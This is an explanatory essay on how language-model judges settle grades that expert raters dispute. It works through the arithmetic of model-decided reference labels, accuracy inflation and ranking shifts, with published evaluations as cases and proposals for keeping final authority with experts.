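# When a model judge settles grades that experts dispute: effects on expert authority, and how to keep the final decision with experts

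## How expert grades become contested and where a model judge enters

Some work, such as a diagnosis, a legal memo or a research report, has no answer key because good answers can be worded differently and bad ones can fail for different reasons. Examining bodies, and more recently AI developers, therefore ask experts to grade it. The experts usually use a rubric, a written list of things that a good answer should contain or avoid, often with points attached. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write much of the work that experts grade, and they also do some of the grading. A language model that grades outputs, usually against written criteria, is called a model judge.

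Experts often disagree when they grade the same work. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and machines grade law exams, describes a 1968 experiment in which seventeen law professors in the US each marked one set of essays, with no scoring guide to follow. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability of one professor's marks was .58, while averaging the marks of all 17 raised it to .96. Almost nobody can afford 17 graders per answer. Most evaluations use two, and the people running them have to decide what to do when the two grades differ.

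### From two blind grades to a reference label

In an invented case, a man tells a medical chatbot that he has had a headache for three days and that ibuprofen does not help. The chatbot recommends rest, fluids and paracetamol, and adds that he should see a doctor if the pain persists. One line of the rubric reads, "Tells the user when to seek urgent care."

Two physicians grade the answer separately, without seeing any other grade, so these are blind grades. Dr A marks the criterion as met because the answer tells the man to see a doctor. Dr B marks it as not met because the answer leaves out the signs that a headache is an emergency, such as sudden onset or a stiff neck with fever. Both have read the text correctly, but they disagree on whether it meets the criterion, so this is now a contested grade.

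Scoring software generally needs a single grade, so somebody has to turn "met" and "not met" into one. This step is called adjudication, and it produces the reference label, which many papers call ground truth. If the reference label is "met", the chatbot gets the points. Anyone who later tests an automatic grader on this item will count "met" as correct and Dr B's grade, "not met", as a mistake, even though nobody has shown that Dr B was wrong.

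One-against-one splits like this are normal. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 physician grades from HealthBench, OpenAI's public benchmark of medical conversations. In that data, 94.1% of cases had grades from exactly two physicians, so most of the disputes (more than a fifth of all cases) had no majority.

### Why competent graders differ

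Sometimes a grader misses an error. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), medical professionals, students and AI researchers checked chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections, and medical experts then reviewed suspicious passages. In about 70% of the comparisons, the first reader had accepted something that the medical expert judged wrong; the reverse happened in under 3%. Selecting suspicious passages inflates the first figure, but small errors in long, mostly correct text are evidently easy to overlook.

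Graders can disagree for reasons other than carelessness. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two collections of human preferences between model answers, in which over 30% of the examples contained disagreement and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those. A medical rubric leaves less room for taste than preferences do, so error may account for a different share of disagreements there.

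Experts also disagree when criteria are vague. "When to seek urgent care" can mean any mention of a doctor or a list of warning signs, and Dr A and Dr B disagreed over which it meant. Precise criteria can help a lot. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), two lawyers who graded legal reasoning issue by issue agreed closely. But according to Nagl's review, graders who share a rubric still differ in severity and in how they interpret the same words. In HealthBench, Borgohain and Mariathas found that value-laden wording in the criteria explained only about 1% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

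Missing context mattered more. Physicians had separately tagged the HealthBench conversations by type of uncertainty. When information was missing or the phrasing was ambiguous, the odds that physicians disagreed on a grade were 2.55 times those for conversations without uncertainty. When the medicine itself was unsettled, the odds were almost the same as without uncertainty (a ratio of 1.01). In the headache case, the two physicians might have agreed without a tiebreaker if they had known the man's age and how suddenly the pain began. But these tags, too, accounted for only about 3% of the variation. Most of the variation is specific to particular pairings of an answer with a criterion and remains unexplained. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data cannot distinguish stable differences in judgement between physicians from inconsistency in one physician's grading.

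That null result for genuine ambiguity seems at odds with the law, where having more than one defensible answer is a recognised reason for graders to differ. German examination law, as Nagl describes it, forbids an examiner to mark a defensible and consistently argued solution as wrong only because it differs from the model solution. Physicians may agree that a good answer should admit uncertainty, even when they would treat the patient differently. Another possible explanation is that tags on whole conversations are too coarse to detect the effect.

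A single pool of disputes will usually mix these causes. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a study of questions about cancer patients' records, each classified dispute went into one of five categories:

- equivalent answers in different words
- an error too small to change a clinical decision
- a real difference in clinical conclusion
- an ambiguous question or ambiguous evidence
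- two correct answers at different levels of detail

These causes of disagreement call for different responses. An ambiguous question should be rewritten, for instance, but nothing needs fixing when two answers are equivalent. A tiebreaker that returns only "met" or "not met" treats all the causes the same way.

### Kappa and alpha

Raw percentages make graders look more consistent than they are, because two people who say "met" most of the time will often coincide by luck. Suppose Dr A and Dr B each grade 100 answers:

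| | Dr B: met | Dr B: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Dr A: met | 85 | 5 |
| Dr A: not met | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 of the 100. Each says "met" 90% of the time, so two graders handing out "met" at random at that rate would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of the answers. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room they fill:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

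If the 90 agreements had been split evenly, with 45 on "met" and 45 on "not met", chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80, while raw agreement would still be 90%.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the grades. Here observed disagreement is 0.10 and expected disagreement is about 0.18, so alpha is about 0.45. Kappa compares two graders, while alpha also handles larger panels, missing grades and ordered scales. On both measures, 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Researchers commonly want an alpha above 0.67, and the two lawyers who used the issue-by-issue rubric reached 0.87.

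Alpha can be low even when graders agree on most items. When two medical experts in Cecil and Freedman's study adjudicated the same 114 passages, they agreed on 81% of them, but alpha was only 0.05. Nearly all the agreement was on "error", and both experts said "no error" on only two passages, so chance alone would have produced almost as much agreement. Neither statistic measures whether the graders are right, because two graders with the same blind spot will score very well on both.

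### Ways of ending a dispute

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) classifies the methods that language-technology papers use to resolve disagreement. The graders can talk until they agree. A designated expert can decide, or another member of the pool can serve as a third grader. The researchers can take a vote, sometimes weighted by each grader's reliability. They can also keep the split itself as the label (a "soft label", here half "met" and half "not met"), or leave the disagreement unresolved and average the grades.

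Many projects combine these methods. Kunilovskaya and colleagues settled their own disputes by discussion and called in a third person when discussion failed. The myeloma study sent disputed answers to a senior haematologist. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people first judged disputed items without seeing each other's decisions, then discussed the ones they still disagreed on. If discussion didn't settle an item, it was decided by a majority of five labels, two of which came from models.

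A soft label leaves a dispute unresolved and keeps Dr B's objection in the data. Cecil and Freedman instead excluded from their reference sets any passages on which their adjudicators disagreed. This also avoids a forced verdict, but it removes some of the hardest cases from the test.

When two physicians disagree on an answer's grade, a model judge breaks the tie in place of a third person. It grades the answer, and its grade becomes the reference label.

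### Four roles for a model

How much power a model has over the headache answer depends on where in this process it comes in.

A model judge can decide grades alone. *FrontierScience* (2026), a benchmark of expert-level science problems, uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to score research answers on a ten-point rubric, where seven points count as a success, so that no human grader has to take part. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) describes GPT-4.1 checking 3,474 of Google's machine-written search summaries against 41,180 rubric criteria, with a separate request for each criterion. In such a design, experts may have written the rubric, but they do not grade the individual answers.

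A model judge can vote as a third grader. In *The Human Side of ML Engineering*, Azamnouri, Le and colleagues (2026) had two people and a model label job advertisements for the skills they required, and took the majority as ground truth. The model's vote can change the result only when the two people disagree, and it then decides any yes-or-no label.

A model judge can advise an expert who makes the final decision. For *StemBind* (2026), a visual reasoning benchmark, models drafted proposals while "final authority remains with two human annotators per item plus an expert adjudicator". For the headache answer, a model might point out that the text names no warning signs and leave the grade to a senior physician. *GrowLoop* (2026), a method for grading conversations, similarly uses the model to widen the range of stated views when its three experts disagree on an item, not to determine correctness.

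A model judge can instead flag items for review and give no grade that counts. In Cecil and Freedman's study, GPT-5 supplied 389 of the 834 passages that went to adjudication, and disagreement among the first readers had not flagged any of those 389. Disagreement between models may also be a useful flag. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed with one another on 93% of texts where several models agreed, but on only 60% where the models diverged. Cruder signals did much worse in HealthBench, where Borgohain and Mariathas barely beat chance when predicting disputes from features such as answer length and wording.

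In practice, a model judge can act as both adviser and voter on the same items. Azamnouri and colleagues describe the model as an independent third annotator, but the two human annotators also reviewed disputed labels alongside the evidence the model cited, and changed some of them.

### What expert authority means in practice

Experts have practical authority over a contested grade when they set the criteria, can overturn any grade, and are answerable for the result. A physician's name on the project is not enough to put physicians in charge of its grades. Nagl's account of the examiner has the same elements. The examiner applies a stated standard, makes the final decision, and reconsiders it when a candidate raises a substantiated objection.

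Each condition can fail even when the others seem to be met. Dr B may have helped write the rubric but have no way to reopen a grade. She may have the right to reopen grades but no list of the ones the model settled, which makes the right of little use. If nobody has to give reasons when a developer challenges the label, nobody is answerable for it, however many experts took part.

Experts don't have to grade everything by hand. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, proposes that experts list the pieces of information an answer must have, should have or must avoid, and that a model only checks whether each piece is present. Every criterion then traces back to something a person selected, wrote or edited. Dr B's objection would become an explicit item, "names sudden onset as a reason to seek emergency care", which would settle much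 of the dispute before grading began. Dietz describes a prototype but reports no trial with graders, and the model can still misjudge whether a piece is present.

### The case for a model tiebreaker, and the worries

Expert time is expensive. *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark, paid each expert $44.1 to $73.5 for one task's reference answer and rubric. With three experts per task, that is roughly $130 to $220 before anyone grades a model's answer. Kunilovskaya and colleagues report costs for people and a model doing the same extraction job. Hand annotation and adjudication of 72 items took about €6,300 of staff time, or about €88 each, while the model processed 2,667 items for €8,300, or about €3 each. The gap in speed can be as large. Azamnouri and colleagues cite a study of clinical documents in which a model judge cut evaluation time by 96% relative to experts.

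Dietz notes that even highly trained graders become inconsistent as they tire and shift their standards as they go, and the disputed items need the most attention. A model judge applies the same instructions to the last item as to the first, and a project can use it whenever two experts disagree, without having to find a third who has the right specialty and the time.

Consistency is a weaker argument for using a model as a tiebreaker than it looks, though, because a consistent model can make the same error every time. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a comparison in which a panel of models was slightly more reliable than clinicians (0.47 against 0.43), and they attribute the difference to self-consistency rather than better judgement. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying a rubric made model judges agree more with each other but not with people.

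A model tiebreaker still saves money and time, which would justify using it if it left the experts' authority intact. There are three reasons to doubt that it does.

The model's decisions may become the standard for judging whether answers are correct. In *JobHop v2* (2026), a dataset of careers drawn from résumés, an AI agent revised the human annotators' labels to remove inconsistencies, and the revised set then served as one of the references for measuring accuracy. The project also kept the original hand labels, which are needed to tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or overwrote a human judgement.

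Experts may also defer to the model, adopting its verdict without looking at the evidence again. Psychologists call related effects anchoring (the pull of a first-seen answer) and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it). An expert who defers still signs the grade, so the record looks the same as if she had thought it through.

The disagreement may also go unrecorded. If the dataset lists the headache answer as "met" and leaves out that Dr B was outvoted, a later reader cannot tell a chatbot that failed from one that agreed with Dr B.

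## What the arithmetic of a deciding vote shows

Azamnouri and colleagues gave their model one vote in three, so how much it decides depends on how often the two human graders disagree.

### The model-settled share

Suppose two experts grade each item pass or fail, blind, and a model casts the third vote. Two experts who agree already have a majority, so the model never changes an agreed grade and decides every contested one. If c is the share of items on which the experts disagree, then

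model-settled share = c

This is true of any model, good or bad, and it makes no difference whether the model grades everything or only the disputed items.

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) reports that pairs of physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 items in a Japanese medical benchmark, so c was 24.4%, or about 222 items. A group centred on physicians settled those items. If a model had cast the third vote instead, it would have decided nearly a quarter of the reference labels.

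The model can choose between Dr A's grade and Dr B's, but it can't impose a pass/fail label that both rejected. A third expert would remove the problem, since three people grading pass or fail always produce a majority. Adding models makes the problem worse, because if three experts and two models vote, the models can together overturn a 2–1 expert majority.

### Vote, average and median

Many rubrics give points instead of a pass or fail, and a project can then combine the three scores in other ways. Here are some invented scores on a ten-point rubric where seven points count as a pass:

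| Expert scores | Model score | Average of three | Median of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 7 | 1 | 5.0 | 7 |
| 6 and 8 | 3 | 5.7 | 6 |
| 6 and 8 | 7 | 7.0 | 7 |
| 4 and 9 | 8 | 7.0 | 8 |

Under averaging, the model always has one third of the weight. On a scale from 0 to 10, it can move the result by up to 3.3 points even when the experts agree completely. In the top row, it turns the experts' unanimous pass into a fail.

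The median (the middle score) always falls within the range of the two experts' scores. If the model's score is inside that range, it becomes the result. Otherwise, the result is the expert score closest to it. The model can therefore change the result by at most the difference between the experts' scores, which is zero when they agree.

The median keeps a grade that both experts agree on, whereas averaging lets the model change it. But averaging gives the model less influence when the experts are far apart. With a pass mark of seven, the median gives the same result as a majority vote, because it reaches seven exactly when at least two of the three scores do. Switching from voting to the median therefore doesn't reduce the model's control over who passes.

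### How the judge's measured accuracy inflates

Teams usually check a model judge by comparing its grades with the reference labels. This comparison is misleading if the judge settled some of those labels itself.

To see by how much, take the 911 items and add two invented inputs. The model gives the same grade as the experts on 90% of the items where they agree (call this p). On contested items it would match a senior expert's decision 55% of the time (call this q), which is barely better than tossing a coin. If the senior expert settles the disputes, the model's measured accuracy is

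(1 − c)p + cq = 0.756 × 0.90 + 0.244 × 0.55 ≈ 81.5%

If the model settles them, it matches the label on every contested item, because the label is its own verdict:

(1 − c)p + c = 0.756 × 0.90 + 0.244 ≈ 92.4%

The model and its grades are the same in both cases, yet its accuracy is 11 points higher in the second. Subtracting one line from the other gives

inflation = c(1 − q)

The 90% cancels out, so a judge that does badly on the easy items gains just as much. Experimenters can measure the inflation by scoring one judge against both sets of labels. The term 1 − q is the reversal rate, which a team can estimate by having experts re-grade, blind, some of the items the model settled.

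The invented 55% may be too pessimistic. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of chatbots that agree too readily with their users, three people labelled 299 items without seeing a model grader's labels. The grader matched the human majority on 93.3% of the items where all three agreed and 78.6% of those where they split two to one. Using 78.6% in the formula cuts the inflation on the 911 items to 5.2 points. But only 28 items had a split, so the true match rate on such items could plausibly be from 60% to 90%.

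The formula also assumes that the judge, when tested, repeats the verdict it gave to settle the dispute. If it does so on only a share s of the contested items, the inflation is c(s − q). For example, when s is 93%, the inflation is 9.3 points instead of 11.

Statisticians who evaluate medical tests know this problem well. The US medical regulator, the FDA, warns in its guidance on diagnostic studies against comparing a new test with a procedure that includes the same test, because the comparison tends to overstate agreement. It also advises against a related method called discrepant analysis (formally defined in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, 2016). Researchers using this method compare a new test with an imperfect older one, treat every result on which the two agree as correct, and run an "arbiter" test on the rest. *Diagnostic test evaluation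 methodology*, a systematic review, also finds that statisticians typically don't recommend the method, because its estimates are biased.

One problem is that nobody checks the agreed results. In a numerical example from the FDA's guidance, two tests disagree on 9 of 220 patients, but they agree and are both wrong on another 7. The 81.5% above has a similar limitation because it measures agreement with experts, and Dr A and Dr B can agree on a wrong grade. The FDA's remedy is to check at least some of the agreed cases, as well as the disputed ones, against a true reference standard.

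Researchers can consult a third opinion without using it to change the labels. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, researchers ran a third test on 86 disputed results. It matched the new system on 55 and the older test on 31. They reported those numbers but reclassified nothing, on the grounds that the third test couldn't establish which result was correct.

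### What happens to scores and rankings

A tiebreaker also changes the score of the system whose answers it grades. The agreed items contribute the same amount whoever settles the disputes. If the model passes a share m of the contested items and experts would pass a share e, then

score shift = c(m − e)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model passes 70% of the contested items and experts would pass 50%. The tested system's score rises by 0.244 × 0.20, or about 4.9 points. Together with the 55% match rate, these inputs fix how the 222 contested items divide:

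| | Senior expert: pass | Senior expert: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model: pass | 83 | 72 |
| Model: fail | 28 | 39 |

The model's grade differs from the senior expert's on 100 items. It raises the system's score on 72 of these and lowers it on 28, and the difference of about 44 items is the 4.9-point shift. If the 100 had split evenly, the score wouldn't have changed, but the judge's measured accuracy would still have been 11 points too high. A stable score is therefore no evidence that the tiebreaker is good. The shift can also be negative. All nine model graders that Hisada and colleagues tried were stricter than the physicians' final labels.

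Suppose system A scores 62% and system B scores 60% under expert adjudication (both scores are invented). If the tiebreaker adds 4.9 points to each, A still leads. But if it grades A's contested answers as experts would and is lenient only with B's, B wins by 64.9% to 62%.

A judge might favour one system for a superficial reason, such as the length of its answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tested this by padding answers with repetitive list items. The model judges of the time sometimes preferred the padded version, though GPT-4 did so much less often than the others.

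The ranking can also reverse when the model treats both systems alike. Suppose it passes an extra 20% of each system's contested answers, and experts dispute 10% of A's answers but 24.4% of B's. A gains 2.0 points and B gains 4.9, so B wins by 64.9% to 64.0%. The order flips whenever B's shift exceeds A's by more than A's true lead.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a more extreme result for judges that supply all the labels. Suppose each question has two possible answers and the judge is strictly weaker than every system it tests, meaning that each system gets right everything the judge gets right. A system then loses a point for disagreeing with the judge whenever it is right and the judge is wrong, so the best system comes last.

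They also show that a judge can agree with the true grades at a rate r and still bias a system's score by up to 1 − r in either direction. Without further information, the ranking of two systems is safe from this bias only if their scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). In the worked example, the model-settled labels would agree with the senior expert's on 89% of items, so the scores would have to differ by more than 22 points. The bias will usually be much smaller than this worst case, but the leading systems often differ by only a few points.

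A team can correct the bias by having experts grade a random sample, measuring the average gap between their grades and the model's, and adjusting the score by that amount. But Dorner and colleagues prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the system it grades, no such correction can cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half.

### The feedback argument

So far the damage is confined to one evaluation. A more worrying argument holds that it grows from one evaluation to the next:

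1. A model settles contested grades, and its verdicts become reference labels.
2. Developers use those labels to train or test the next judge.
3. The next judge agrees closely with the labels, partly because it makes the same errors as the earlier model.
4. Developers treat the close agreement as a reason to use fewer experts.
5. With fewer experts, models settle a larger share of the next set of labels.

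The arithmetic proves the first step, which is that the model's verdicts make up a share c of the labels in any project that uses the voting rule.

Developers also use model-made labels to build and test judges. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports that senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 code directories in a benchmark used to measure a judge's agreement, and that a model tuned to their scores labelled the other 39. *JudgeLM* (2023) describes judges trained on 100,000 judgments that GPT-4 generated for about $4,000. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing pipelines either treat judge outputs as ground truth or apply only heuristic corrections. The Wahi and JudgeLM cases support the argument only by analogy, because the models supplied whole labels rather than breaking ties between experts.

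The next judge will not necessarily look more accurate than it is. Its inflation is again c(s − q), where s is now the share of contested items on which it agrees with the old tiebreaker and q is its own match rate with the senior expert. Suppose both models match the expert 55% of the time and their errors are independent. They then agree with each other on 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5% of contested items, and the new judge's measured accuracy is about one point too low. If they agree on 80%, it is 6.1 points too high. The argument therefore depends on judges sharing errors, which is an empirical question.

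There is decent evidence that model judges share mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine model judges on short language-reasoning items that a hundred people had labelled, and found 51 items on which all nine were wrong. If each judge erred independently on 30% of items, all nine would be wrong together on about one item in 50,000. On 29 of the 51, at least half of the people had agreed on one label, so ambiguity doesn't fully explain the shared mistakes. Training makes shared mistakes even more likely, because a judge that learns to match the labels on contested items learns to match the old tiebreaker.

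Researchers cite high agreement as grounds for using fewer people. In 2023, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* listed less human involvement as a benefit of model judges. Azamnouri and colleagues cite a finding that models could replace 9–33% of manual annotation in software engineering without a significant change in agreement, if the model's confidence determined which items it labelled. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a large collection of web text, six people labelled 1,150 documents, and each agreed more with two strong models than with the other people. The developers used this to justify measuring their labelling software against models.

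However, all of those comparisons used human labels. None shows a team dropping experts because a judge agreed with labels that another model had settled, so this link is conjecture. Agreement figures can also rise when only the reference labels change. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* kept the texts and the models' labels fixed and changed the human reference from individual coders to the majority of three, which raised alpha by 0.08 on average.

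The arithmetic limits the loop's growth, which people who make the argument tend to overlook. As long as two experts grade every item blind, the model settles only c of the labels in each round. Even if it got all of them wrong, 75.6% of the labels in the worked example would still be grades that both physicians gave. The loop can grow past that limit only if projects cut the number of experts. With one expert per item, there is no second grade to disagree with, so nobody can calculate c, and the usual warning sign is gone. The full loop is plausible but unproven. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses the term "judge drift" for benchmarks that come to favour the style of a single judge, but it asserts the effect without measuring it over successive rounds.

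### When a model tiebreaker makes the labels better

An obvious reply is that the model might be better than the experts, in which case letting it settle disputes would make the labels more accurate. This can be true. Suppose each contested item has a correct grade. Let t be the tiebreaker's chance of finding it, and h the chance for whoever would otherwise settle the dispute. Then

change in label accuracy = c(t − h)

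The reply holds when t is greater than h on the contested items. It isn't enough for the model to be more accurate than the experts who disagreed. When two experts split on a pass/fail item, exactly one of them is right, so they average 50% on contested items however skilled they are. A tiebreaker that is right 55% of the time beats that average and raises label accuracy by 1.2 points over a coin toss. But if a senior physician would have been right 70% of the time, using the model in her place lowers label accuracy by 3.7 points. High overall accuracy doesn't show that t is greater than h either, because most of it can come from items on which the experts agreed.

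We also can't infer t from the match rate q, because the senior expert can be wrong too. Suppose she is right on 80% of contested items, her errors are independent of the model's, and the model matches her 55% of the time. The model is then right on about 58%, far below her 80%. If she is right on only 60%, the same match rate means the model is right on 75% and should replace her. The FDA's guidance on medical tests makes the same point that poor agreement with an imperfect comparison can mean the new test is worse or better, and that there is "no statistical solution" for telling which.

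To find out, a team needs evidence from outside the dispute, such as a later biopsy that confirms or refutes a diagnosis. Many rubric lines have no such evidence. Whether "see a doctor if the pain persists" satisfies "Tells the user when to seek urgent care" depends on what the physicians who set the standard meant. A model can be more accurate than those physicians about what they meant only if they have already agreed on an answer.

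## How published evaluations settle disputes and what they record

If a model has the third vote, readers can work out how many labels it decided from how often the two human graders disagreed. The study of job advertisements by Azamnouri and colleagues explains its voting rule clearly but doesn't report how often the graders disagreed.

### A model with the third vote

The team collected 1,000 job advertisements, half for machine learning and half for software engineering. Two people and a model separately marked whether each one asked for collaboration skills and whether it asked for communication skills, which makes 2,000 labels in all. The team tried four models and, for each skill, used the one that agreed best with the two people, which was a small Llama model for collaboration and a larger DeepSeek model for communication.

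Readers can reconstruct the missing number approximately. In a passage about a different experiment, the paper mentions that the two people agreed on 482 of the 500 machine-learning advertisements, which leaves 18 on which the model had the deciding vote. The published kappas point to the same number. For communication, the final kappa between the two people was 0.919, and 72.2% of the final labels were "yes". If both people said "yes" at about that rate, then

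chance agreement ≈ 0.722² + 0.278² ≈ 0.60

disagreement ≈ (1 − 0.919) × (1 − 0.60) ≈ 3.2%, or 16 advertisements

The same calculation gives 2 advertisements for collaboration, which brings the total from 16 to 18. The paper has no such count for the software-engineering half, but the kappas there imply about 7 more contested labels. The model therefore decided roughly 25 of the 2,000 labels, a little over 1%.

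The contested labels are too few to change the study's main results. Even if the model got all 16 contested communication labels wrong in the same direction, the share of machine-learning advertisements that ask for communication skills would move by only 3.2 percentage points.

The model's advice probably mattered more than its vote. After the labelling, the two people reviewed the disagreements and the evidence the model had cited. They changed one "no" for communication to "yes" because the model had cited "mentoring" and "coaching others" in an advertisement for an engineering manager. They changed another label from "yes" to "no" because the model had pointed to the study's rule that phrases about teamwork count only as collaboration. In other cases they kept their label, most often when the model had treated a single mention of mentoring as enough. Azamnouri and colleagues write that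 the purpose of the review "was not to defer to the LLM", and the labels that were kept support this, but they don't report how many labels changed and how many stayed. Judging by the final kappas, the model disagreed with each person more than five times as often as the two people disagreed with each other, so there were many more labels that its advice could change than labels that its vote could decide.

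The review also makes the agreement figures harder to interpret. On the machine-learning advertisements, agreement between the two people rose from 0.966 to 0.980 for collaboration and from 0.913 to 0.919 for communication. Agreement between the model and the people on communication also rose, from about 0.7 to between 0.75 and 0.80. Some of that increase came from better instructions to the model, and some may have come from people changing their labels after reading the model's evidence, but the paper doesn't separate the two.

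When the team compared the model with an older kind of text classifier, they used only advertisements on which the two people agreed. This kept the model's own deciding votes out of the answer key, so the inflation that comes from scoring a judge against its own verdicts didn't arise. (Some of the agreed labels may still have been agreed only after the review.)

Azamnouri and colleagues also suggest that because the model's labels track the human ones closely, future users of the method could limit human work to periodic audits and borderline cases that the model flags. This is so far only a proposal, but it is the step in the feedback argument where high agreement leads to fewer people checking the labels.

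### Two models in a five-way vote

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* gives models a larger role, and the human labels overruled in it came from experts. The study re-examined two collections of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval, in which each summary had a label for whether it contained a "hallucination", a claim that the original article didn't support. According to the study, three expert annotators had judged each summary, and a fixed rule had turned their judgements into one label.

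GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged every summary. Each model gave a reason and, if it found a hallucination, quoted the passage. If the old label and the two models did not all agree, two human adjudicators reviewed the case. Both had co-written the study, one as an AI engineer and the other as a research assistant, and neither had worked with these collections or on hallucination before. They decided separately and could see the old label and everything the models had written before they did so.

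Cases that discussion couldn't settle went to a vote of five labels: the old label, one from each model and one from each adjudicator. At that point the adjudicators are split by definition, so their votes cancel out. That leaves the old label and the two models:

- If the models agree with each other, they win 3–2 with the help of one adjudicator, whatever the old label was.
- If the models disagree with each other, the old label decides.

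So three experts together have one vote and cannot outvote two models that agree. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* doesn't report how many cases went to a vote. But the adjudicators agreed from the start on 36 of the 41 disputed QAGS-C summaries and 83 of the 100 SummEval summaries they reviewed, so at most 5 QAGS-C cases and 17 SummEval cases could have gone to a vote.

Both models looked more accurate against the new labels:

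| | Old labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini on QAGS-C | 87.66% | 96.17% |
| GPT on QAGS-C | 85.96% | 90.21% |
| Gemini on SummEval | 86.89% | about 90.69% |
| GPT on SummEval | 88.66% | about 91.00% |

The new SummEval figures are estimates because the adjudicators reviewed only the first 100 of 242 disputed summaries and the team assumed the results would hold for the other 142.

The voting rule can't explain most of the improvement. QAGS-C has 235 summaries, and Gemini matched the old labels on 206 of them and the new labels on 226. If five cases were decided by vote and all five had gone against Gemini, it would still have matched 221, or 94.0%, so the adjudicators' own decisions account for at least three quarters of its gain.

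Those decisions followed the models often, but not always:

| Who disagreed with the other two | Adjudicators sided with them: QAGS-C | Adjudicators sided with them: SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Both models, against the old label | 15 of 21 | 55 of 63 |
| Gemini, against GPT and the old label | 6 of 8 | 20 of 27 |
| GPT, against Gemini and the old label | 1 of 12 | 3 of 10 |

The last row is weak evidence that the adjudicators were willing to overrule a model. In all 11 QAGS-C cases where they rejected GPT's lone verdict, GPT had reported no hallucination and Gemini had quoted a passage as one, so the adjudicators were agreeing with Gemini. The pattern is much clearer when the cases are grouped by whether a model had quoted a passage. When at least one model had, the adjudicators found a hallucination in 29 of 30 QAGS-C cases and 65 of 71 SummEval cases. When neither had, they found one in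 5 of 11 QAGS-C cases and 8 of 29 SummEval cases.

The models may have helped the adjudicators find real errors that tired annotators had missed, since a quoted passage is easy to compare with the article. But the adjudicators may also have sided with the models because people who are shown a claimed error tend to agree with the claim. The hardest cases to explain are the 34 SummEval summaries that had been labelled clean but that both models flagged. A clean label required the top mark for consistency from all three experts, yet the adjudicators sided with the models on all 34. Some of these are probably genuine corrections, but nobody can say how many, because the study had no adjudicators who worked without the models' output. The paper acknowledges that seeing the models' reasons and quotations can influence adjudicators.

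The 194 QAGS-C summaries on which the old label and both models agreed kept their labels without further review. As in discrepant analysis, this procedure misses any error that all three share.

### Choosing between contradictory evaluations

Models can also settle a dispute between two whole evaluations. Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, started from three published studies in which people had rated machine-written text. Two other teams had repeated each study, one confirming the original results and the other contradicting them, and the organisers had no way to tell which was right.

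Huidrom and Belz gave models the same texts and nearly the same instructions as the human raters. They put the models into twelve groups of three or four, averaged the scores within each group, and compared the averages with the human results. In all three cases, the averages resembled the results of the original study and the repeat that confirmed it. They conclude that the repeat that contradicted the original is probably the unreliable one.

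In one of the three studies, people had rated summaries of meetings. All nine groups of models that Huidrom and Belz used there correlated with the original ratings at 0.89 or more, where 1 is a perfect match, and with the contradictory repeat at around 0. But each correlation rests on only seven averages, six for summarising systems and one for summaries written by people. The original raters and all the models scored the human-written summaries far above the rest. Recalculating the correlations from the published averages without those summaries gives only about 0.2 to 0.6 for the models, while the confirming human repeat still correlates with the original at about 0.88. Most of the models' apparent agreement therefore came from scoring the human-written summaries highest, and the models offer much weaker evidence about how the six systems compare.

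The other two studies have similar problems. One compares only three systems, and with three data points a high correlation can easily arise by chance. The other asked people to rate basketball reports on three qualities, and the result for grammar was mixed. One group of models correlated with the original study at 0.70 and with the contradictory repeat at 0.36. Huidrom and Belz themselves require strong disagreement before anyone relies on this method, and this result doesn't meet that requirement.

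They argue that teams can use the method without validating the models for each new subject, because the models' agreement with each other and with one of the human evaluations is a built-in check. This seems too optimistic, because the twelve groups are overlapping combinations of only eight models, and model judges tend to share mistakes.

Still, the comparison can be a good reason to look for an error. Huidrom and Belz suggest that a bug may have detached the scores from the texts in the contradictory repeat of the meeting study, and another bug may have reversed the signs in the basketball study. Someone with the raw data could check both suggestions without relying on a model judge.

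### Drafts for experts to correct

A model can influence a label before any dispute arises. Google's guide *Build an expert judge*, published by Chrome for Developers, is for web developers who want a model to grade their product's output. Its example is an app that writes slogans and chooses colours for companies. The guide recommends having three or more experts, in this case brand designers, write a rubric and then grade 30 to 50 samples as pass or fail. The majority grade becomes the ground truth for testing the model judge.

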